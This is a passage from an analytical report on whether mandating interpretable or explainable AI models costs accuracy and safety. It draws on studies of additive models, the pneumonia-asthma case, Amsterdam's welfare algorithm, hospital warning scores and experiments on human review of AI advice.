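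A real policy may have had this effect. Some American localities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, to help people with convictions. In a large field experiment that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks then increased significantly. Employers who could no longer see the record may have used race as a substitute.

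The theorem does not show that the most accurate model is the fairest. Reading every essay gives the college its best intake, but only ten of the 50 are disadvantaged, fewer than under the grades-only rule. The rule that improves on both measures here must use applicants' group membership, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

The theorem doesn't contradict Rudin either. It assumes that the designer knows everyone's true merit, so there is no estimation error and only the class gap remains. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a better rule exists but not how much better it is, and Rudin claims that the improvement is usually small. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of simplicity also covers short decision trees and rules that drop variables, but not most points scores or additive models, which can give the same total to people with different features. The result is therefore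 more of a concern for a hospital that replaces a neural network with a three-question tree than for one that chooses an explainable boosting machine.

### What comparisons on tables of data show

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that only black boxes can be highly accurate. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives, five of which were black boxes: two methods that combine many boosted decision trees, a random forest (which averages many trees) and two neural networks. They used 20 tables of data, half for predicting a category and half for predicting a number. To compare the methods fairly, they tried many settings for each, in 68,500 runs altogether. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tables. This refutes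 the claim that interpretable models are always less accurate, but they could still be modestly less accurate on average.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found such a loss. They wanted to test post-hoc explanations, but for reference they also trained several models directly on the outcomes. They used 13 real tables, eight of which involved predicting a category, including breast cancer, diabetes and spam. They split each table at random 20 times, training on three-quarters of the records and testing on the rest. Their results, with the black-box figure averaged over four kinds of model, were:

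| Model | AUC | Wrongly ranked pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.900 | 100 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

The additive model ranks 17 more pairs of records wrongly out of every 1,000 than the four black boxes do on average, an increase of about a fifth. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to interactions between features, so an explainable boosting machine, which can represent those between two features, might close part of the gap. But a company would deploy the best of the four black boxes, which would widen the gap. The eight tables were also small, with 270 to 5,404 records, and complex models have the most estimation error on small tables, so the gap may be wider on larger ones.

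Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, although this advantage narrowed over time. The subtraction predicts this effect of size. But additive models could match neural networks and still be less accurate than the best black box. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux tested 45 tabular datasets in 2022 for *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* and found that methods combining many decision trees beat neural networks.

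In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared an additive model that included every pair of inputs with a wide range of other methods on a benchmark of 300 tables. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories, and might have ranked higher if they had tuned its settings. However, including every pair made it less interpretable than most additive models.

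Dimitriadis and colleagues then tested the models on cases that differed from the training data, as might happen when a hospital starts to serve a different population. They removed a region from the middle of each table, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that combines boosted trees, on 18 of 22 tables. Two tables account for most of the average advantage, and the researchers chose the missing regions to be hard to predict. Still, the result suggests that ordinary benchmarks may understate the value of smooth curves, because they test on cases similar to the training data.

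A developer who wants an interpretable model also has to find the right one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of data, with no black-box models for comparison. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead at predicting categories, the task in most loan and diagnosis decisions, and measurable features of a table were of little help in choosing a method. Methods that look for the simplest possible model also took much longer to train. A company that tries only one simple method to satisfy a rule may therefore lose more accuracy than it would have with the best interpretable model.

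Black-box models have also improved. Developers now pretrain large neural networks on many tables, so the networks need few records to learn a new table. These tabular foundation models keep the flexibility of a large model class but reduce its estimation error, which weakens simple models' advantage on small tables. In tests by the analyst firm AIMultiple, such models took the top nine places on tables of up to 1,000 rows. On small tables of only numbers, the best of them had an average AUC of 0.937, against 0.912 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. Logistic regression fell to 0.775 on tables that mixed numbers with categories.

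These results come from a single firm's own test, and logistic regression is a weaker baseline than a good additive model. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* discusses another benchmark, in which boosted trees still did better on some tables, such as smaller ones with many categories. That benchmark did not include even logistic regression. Testing the newest black boxes against explainable boosting machines would better show how much a mandate would reduce accuracy now than another comparison with black boxes from a few years ago.

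Switching to a good additive model appears to reduce accuracy only slightly on most tables of data, and sometimes not at all. The loss is likely to be larger when a table has many records and inputs, when interactions among several inputs matter, or when the developer switches to a very short tree or a plain linear formula instead.

### Images, sound and text

A chest X-ray measuring 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, none of which means anything alone. An additive model would have to give each pixel its own curve, so a given brightness at one spot would always add the same amount to the risk of cancer, whatever surrounded it. But a tumour can appear almost anywhere in a lung, and doctors recognise it by its shape and texture, which are patterns across many pixels. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would not help much, since there are about 500 billion pairs. Sound presents the same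 difficulty, as does text, where putting "no" before "sign of cancer" reverses the meaning.

The class gap should therefore be large for raw images and sound and for most uses of text. Grinsztajn and colleagues contrast deep learning's "tremendous progress" on images and text with its unclear advantage on tables. Their comparison covers where neural networks have succeeded, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose. That loss is largely unmeasured, partly because researchers have little reason to test a model they expect to fail.

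Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by turning the data into a table first. An additive model can use Selbæk and Hammer's spam dataset because it describes each email with 57 numbers, such as how often particular words appear. A radiologist could similarly record the size and outline of a growth on a scan and enter them in a points score. If a neural network makes the measurements instead, a nurse can check the addition but cannot see how the network arrived at the size. The complete system is still a black box by the strict definition, as are the language models that some developers are trying to make interpretable.

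An explanation mandate is therefore least likely to cause a switch to interpretable models where switching would reduce accuracy the most. If a regulator banned black-box models for reading scans, hospitals would probably go back to having radiologists read the scans without AI.

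## When a loss of accuracy costs safety

A hospital that replaces a black-box model with a simpler, less accurate one will miss more patients in danger. The third premise of the case against explanation mandates is that such mistakes cause harm, and they usually do when staff rely on a model's warnings. But an accuracy score counts only the mistakes that show up in a test. A black-box model may also have a flaw that testing missed and that someone would have noticed in a simpler model. That flaw may do more harm than the lower accuracy.

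### Accuracy against a hidden flaw

Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will deteriorate. A black-box model would alert staff to 85% of them and an interpretable model to 80%, with equal numbers of false alarms. The interpretable model would miss 100 patients, compared with 75 for the black box.

Now suppose that the black box may have a flaw affecting 60 of the 500, perhaps people with a particular chronic illness. With the flaw, it catches only 20% of this group instead of 85%, so it misses 48 of them instead of 9. That adds 39 misses. If p is the chance of such a flaw, the black box misses 75 + 39p patients on average, and the interpretable model is safer only if

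p > 25 ÷ 39 ≈ 64%.

This condition is hard to meet, because p is the chance that the flaw exists, testing misses it, and people who read the interpretable model notice and correct it. If testing found the flaw, the developers would fix it. People would have to correct the interpretable model because, if it were trained on the same records, it would probably have the same flaw. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 86% for p to reach 64%.

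The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Extra misses from lower accuracy | Extra misses from the flaw | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 39 | 64% |
| Interpretable model catches 83% | 10 | 39 | 26% |
| Interpretable model catches 84% | 5 | 39 | 13% |
| Flaw affects 120 patients | 25 | 78 | 32% |
| Flaw affects 30 patients | 25 | 19.5 | None: black box always safer |
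| Flaw cuts detection to 50% | 25 | 21 | None: black box always safer |

The choice between an interpretable model and a black box depends mostly on the gap in accuracy. On tabular data, a good additive model is often within a percentage point or two of the best black box, and then even a modest chance that the black box has a serious hidden flaw is enough to favour the additive model. If a hospital switched to a crude three-question decision tree, its detection rate might fall by ten percentage points, and avoiding a flaw of the size in the example could not justify that loss.

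A model can also have more than one flaw. If four separate groups of 60 each had a 20% chance of being affected by a flaw, the black box would miss 31 more patients on average, more than the 25 it saves. But a hospital that monitors its results may find a flaw and fix it. If staff discovered the original flaw halfway through the 10,000 patients, it would cause about 20 misses, and the black box would still miss fewer patients overall.

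### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a hidden flaw comes from American research on pneumonia in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

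The researchers also tried a program that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, the opposite of what doctors would expect.

The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

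The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the network in a clinical trial because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

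Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, and it almost never reveals flaws of this kind. The records held back for testing came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics had received the same intensive care. A model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma would have scored better on the test than one a doctor had corrected.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They trained an additive model with ten pairs of inputs and compared it with other methods:

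| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The researchers did not retrain a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the additive model with pairs closed most of that gap. It also predicted hospital readmissions from almost 4,000 inputs as well as boosted trees did, although nobody could read through all the terms of a model that size.

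The additive model's curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that researchers had missed in the earlier project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s suspected that the neural network had learned such patterns.

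This supports the decision not to deploy the network, since removing the asthma pattern would have left other flaws in place. It also weakens the case for a compromise in which a hospital uses a simple model to find flaws, corrects them in the black box and then uses the black box, because the black box may have flaws that the simple model lacks.

Still, the neural network was never used on patients, so nobody knows whether it would have harmed them. It is also unknown how many patients the less accurate model misjudged, but the accuracy gap was large on the first set of records. The researchers chose caution although no rule required it. With modern additive models, they could be equally cautious and lose much less accuracy.

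### Amsterdam's welfare check

Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Being able to inspect a model is less useful when nobody knows what a correct one would look like. Amsterdam's welfare department had this problem with Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so a wrongful investigation is itself harmful.

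The city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque methods, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that gained access to the project. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

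The city measured bias as the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch applicants had given no cause for investigation, compared with 33% of the others, so by this measure the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

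The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. In testing, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a public government website, it announced that fewer people would face unnecessary investigations.

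In the 2023 pilot, the model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More Dutch applicants wrongly flagged | More women wrongly flagged |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged; non-Western applicants almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged |
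| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost equal | City did not try to correct the bias |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

With so few applications, chance may account for part of these differences. But the pilot also failed at its main purpose, since investigations increased and the model was no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on consultants.

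The choice of an explainable model should not be blamed for this failure. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model flagged too many applicants because the city had set its threshold too low, which the city could easily have corrected. A neural network trained on the same records would have had the same mismatch and learned from the same labels, which the city admitted were partly subjective. Reweighting changes the training data rather than the form of the model, so it could also have failed with a black box.

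The city did not run a black-box model alongside Smart Check, so the pilot provides no direct comparison. Rotterdam had used a more complex method, boosted decision trees, to look for welfare fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center, that system was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

Explainability did not prevent the failure either. Officials could inspect every curve in the model, but a curve for the number of registered addresses does not look wrong the way the asthma rule does. The city discovered both biases by counting the people the model had wrongly flagged. Stopping the pilot spared some people an investigation, but the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

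### Treatments that work without an explanation

Amsterdam learned more from trying out its model than from reading it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI mainly by such trials, as it already judges treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

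London also points out that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because more people taking them developed cancer and died.

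London concludes from this history that patients suffer when doctors value explanations above careful testing. If a less accurate model misses more disease, a blanket preference for it is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the loss. London wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, rather than have hospitals trust any model with a high score. London also wants developers to test each system on data from varied settings and run trials that compare it with standard care and measure patient outcomes.

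On this view, the model correctly predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provided, so the asthma pattern was not an error. The mistake would have been to use the model to decide who needed that care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) similarly argues that the original model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. London's remedy is to restrict the model to tested uses, while Caruana's is to make it readable so that doctors can find the patterns that need repair.

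London's remedy is harder to apply than it sounds. To test directly whether the pneumonia model was safe for admission decisions, a hospital would have had to send some asthmatic patients home based on its predictions. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data. A trial can include safeguards, such as having a doctor review each decision, but someone must first suspect where the danger lies. Inspecting the model takes little effort and can show where to look before any patient is at risk.

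Critics of London also reply that accurate warnings do not help patients unless doctors act on them. People often reject a computer's advice after seeing it make a mistake, and more so when they cannot see how it works. In the invented example, suppose that doctors act on 90% of the interpretable model's correct warnings, and so respond to 360 of the 500 deteriorating patients. If they act on only 80% of the black box's correct warnings, they respond to 340, even though it detects more patients. They would respond to the same number with either model if they acted on about 85% of the black box's correct warnings. Experiments have to settle whether explanations do make doctors respond better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that a hospital can keep the black box and still gain some of this benefit, because even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more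 accurate together.

London can accept this reply, since a trial that measures patients' outcomes also measures whether doctors follow the model. The argument is therefore strong for a black box that has passed such a trial, but much weaker for one that has only a high AUC on old records, because the pneumonia network also had one.

### Hospital warning scores

Hospitals already choose between simple and complex models when they monitor patients on ordinary wards. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for six observations, including breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and a nurse can add up the points by hand. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* notes that NHS England requires ambulance services and acute hospitals to use the updated version, NEWS2. American hospitals can also buy AI scores, whose makers promise earlier warnings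 and fewer false alarms.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared three of these products with three simple scores. They used records of 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites in the north-eastern United States. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose a high-risk threshold for each score that produced a similar rate of false alarms:

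| Score | Type | AUC | Patients with an alert | Deteriorating patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI (boosted trees) | 0.895 | 46,682 | 3,982 |
| NEWS2 | Points score | 0.831 | 50,512 | 5,769 |
| NEWS | Points score | 0.829 | 51,491 | 5,455 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI score | 0.828 | 29,036 | 8,766 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI score | 0.808 | 37,996 | 7,726 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points score | 0.757 | 60,547 | 5,865 |

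eCART, the best black box, was clearly better than NEWS, the best points score. It missed 1,473 fewer deteriorating patients and raised alerts for 4,809 fewer people. That is 44 fewer misses for every 500 patients who deteriorated, more than the 39 extra misses from the hidden flaw in the invented example. eCART also warned earlier, a median of 11 hours before deterioration, compared with 8 for NEWS. At a lower threshold, the two scores caught almost the same number of patients, but NEWS raised alerts for 41,540 more people. False alarms also reduce safety, because they draw nurses away from other patients and lead staff to ignore warnings.

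But Epic's index, though more complex than NEWS, had a lower AUC, and its median warning came only one hour ahead. In these hospitals, a rule that made doctors replace Epic's index with NEWS would have improved accuracy. However, Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies of Epic's index elsewhere, two of which appeared to find it better than NEWS.

Some of the researchers work for AgileMD, which sells eCART. The team calculated eCART's scores from past records and did not know how often staff had already noticed that a patient was getting worse. A warning prevents no harm if the nurse already knows that the patient is getting worse, so the 1,473 additional detections do not translate directly into lives saved. Edelson and colleagues do cite a study in which high-risk patients were less likely to die after hospitals introduced an earlier version of eCART.

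A larger study by an overlapping team also found an advantage over NEWS. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 1.8 million past admissions to 21 hospitals. Its AUC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.775 for an older version of eCART based on logistic regression. When the new model ran in real time on a further 206,000 admissions, its AUC was 0.828.

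In the largest of the three hospital groups, however, the older version did slightly better on past records, with an AUC of 0.812 against 0.807 for the new version. This may be because staff there appear to have recorded breathing rates less often, and the new model's most important input is the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. The researchers did not test this explanation. Unlike a drug's effect, a model's accuracy can depend on how carefully nurses fill in charts, so a hospital needs to test even a well-proven model on its own patients.

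These studies probably overstate how much an explanation mandate would reduce accuracy. eCART uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results and trends over time, while NEWS uses only a few current observations. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to both these additional inputs and its use of boosted trees. An additive model could use the same 97 inputs, but neither study tested one. Comparing eCART with that model would be a fairer test of a mandate, and the results on other tabular data suggest the gap would be much smaller than the one between eCART and NEWS.

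## Whether explanations and human review catch errors

The fourth premise of the case against explanation mandates is that explanations prevent less harm than the explainable model's worse performance causes. In the invented hospital example, staff caught 20% of the black-box model's misses, but they would have to catch a third of the points score's misses to leave patients no worse off. Experiments on people who work with AI give some idea of whether explanations can help staff catch that many.

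### From an explanation to a corrected mistake

An explanation prevents harm only if someone reads it, notices that the model has gone wrong, overrides the output and replaces it with something better. A busy nurse may never open the explanation. A doctor may read it and find it convincing even though the model's diagnosis is wrong, or may have doubts but not dare to act on them. The doctor's own diagnosis may also be wrong.

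Because each step depends on the one before, the losses multiply. Suppose that a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Staff read 80% of the explanations, notice the fault in half of the faulty ones they read, act on 80% of the faults they notice, and then choose the right answer 75% of the time. They correct

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 24 errors.

People also see faults that aren't there. If the explanations lead staff to override 3% of the 900 correct outputs, staff add 27 errors and the explanations do more harm than good, even though every step succeeded at least half the time.

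An explanation can also help without exposing any mistakes, by persuading people to accept good advice they would have ignored. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and its explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 20 points more likely to follow wrong advice. People would catch fewer of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, assuming they get the answer right when they reject wrong advice. An experiment that reports only average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether explanations helped people catch errors.

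### A British experiment on refused credit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, published an experiment in February 2025 that does separate the two. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

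Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful rejections. In one wrongful rejection, the algorithm used wrong data, counting a debt collection against an applicant whose profile showed none. In the other two, the data were right but the logic was faulty. The algorithm rejected one applicant because of debt collections alone, despite an income of £180,000, and rejected another without taking into account an income of £280,000.

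The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with their sources and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third added sources and averages to the second, and the fourth also stated the exact rule. The table gives the share of participants who judged correctly, and the share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision:

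| Explanation | All five decisions | Wrong data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant factor ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Factors used, sources and averages | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with the exact rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Listing all the available data made people slightly worse at spotting wrong inputs, perhaps because they had more entries to check, but considerably better at challenging faulty logic. By contrast, adding the exact rule to an otherwise identical explanation cut the share who challenged the logic's reliance on one factor by 12 percentage points. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it instead of asking whether it made sense. People who saw the rule were also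 more confident than those who saw the full list, although they did worse.

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results cannot show whether any explanation works better than none. The full list may also have had an unfair advantage. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), only the message above it warned that the algorithm did not always consider everything in the table, which may have prompted people to look for neglected factors. The researchers also based the "correct" answers on faulty logic on their own simplified model of who repays, so they marked participants wrong for thinking that debt collections should outweigh a high salary.

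With those reservations, the results suggest that telling refused applicants the main reasons, as American lenders must already do, helps them correct a mistake in their records but is a poor way to discover that the lender's model is bad. Such reasons resemble the second explanation, and 94% of participants managed to correct a mistake.

### Readable models and biased models

The British result fits an older one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the simple arithmetic behind the predictions, such as adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

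The researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected that seeing the arithmetic might help people notice the error. Those who saw a simple version of the arithmetic were better at predicting the model's prices, so they understood it, but that evidently did not lead them to question whether its price for the apartment was sensible.

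Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. The harm therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, and a simple change removed it. But transparency did not help participants catch errors in any of the four experiments.

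These were members of the public guessing prices, and doctors might do better with patients. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to decide why patients could not breathe properly, and without AI help they were right about 73% of the time (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 with one. The explanation was a heat map that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model most.

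The researchers also showed the clinicians models that they had deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density indicates age, rather than the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not help them recover. This is the automation bias that worried the FDA, and it persisted even when the heat maps showed evidence of the fault.

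The researchers in the pneumonia project did notice a similar flaw, the asthma rule. One difference is that they were reading a list of general rules before anyone used the model, and were looking for problems. The clinicians in the experiment saw one patient at a time, with a picture that they had to interpret themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also read their own model in advance, which is how they knew it would err on an apartment with too many bathrooms. An explanation may therefore be more useful to a developer or inspector who studies the whole model than to the person who uses its output, but many explanation mandates are written for the person who uses the output.

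### Explanations from language models

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check than a coloured X-ray, provided that the stated reasons are the real ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report one of the more favourable trials. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and a scan. A control group worked without AI, and three groups received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in different forms:

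| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Correct diagnoses they followed | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

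The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself sound. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. It seems to have helped more than the list of five diagnoses, but it did not help more than a bare diagnosis, since radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw detailed reasoning. Much of the improvement probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when the researchers told it to reason step by step, and from radiologists following its correct diagnoses somewhat more. In the cases where every form of advice was equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, although a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still found a benefit.

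Citations are another way to let doctors check advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians a system that answers questions and shows the medical sources it relied on. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time when they first answered alone, and 82.6% of the time after seeing the system's answer and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

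The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the system's answer. When the system was wrong and the physicians had initially been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may have been to harder questions. Still, apparent support from sources seems to have led physicians to accept bad advice as well as good.

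Expertise may affect how susceptible people are to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on AI. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with diagnosing skin conditions on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Explanations from a language model increased automation bias among the lay people, while the doctors were more resilient. The lead author, quoted in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". This is a difficulty for rules such as the GDPR's, which direct explanations at members of the public.

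Specialists sometimes gain from explanations that show them where to look. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7% when the system also explained its predictions. Individually, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes a smaller effect in 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance.

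Explanations helped most in these trials when the model was usually right and the reader could compare its reasons with a scan or a source. They helped least when the model was wrong in a plausible way, which is when they are needed for safety. None of the trials shows that adding explanations to the same advice increased the share of errors people caught by anything like the amount the hospital needed. The fourth premise therefore looks right more often than not for doctors, loan applicants and others who see one decision at a time. If the interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the black box, however, the explanation has little lost accuracy to make up for, and helping a developer find one serious flaw before release may be enough.

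### How well people and AI decide together

Besides explanations, many laws require a person to review what the system produces. Lawmakers tend to assume that a person and a computer together will make fewer mistakes than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023.

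Each result is a Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Showing people an explanation made no significant difference.

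The average conceals two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's tests of equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
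| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the computer. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell good predictions from bad ones. If that is right, human review works best where the AI is weakest and becomes a burden as the AI becomes more accurate than its reviewers.

Most of those studies used older, predictive AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone,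 but the studies differed in many other ways, and the AIs that explained themselves may also have been better AIs.

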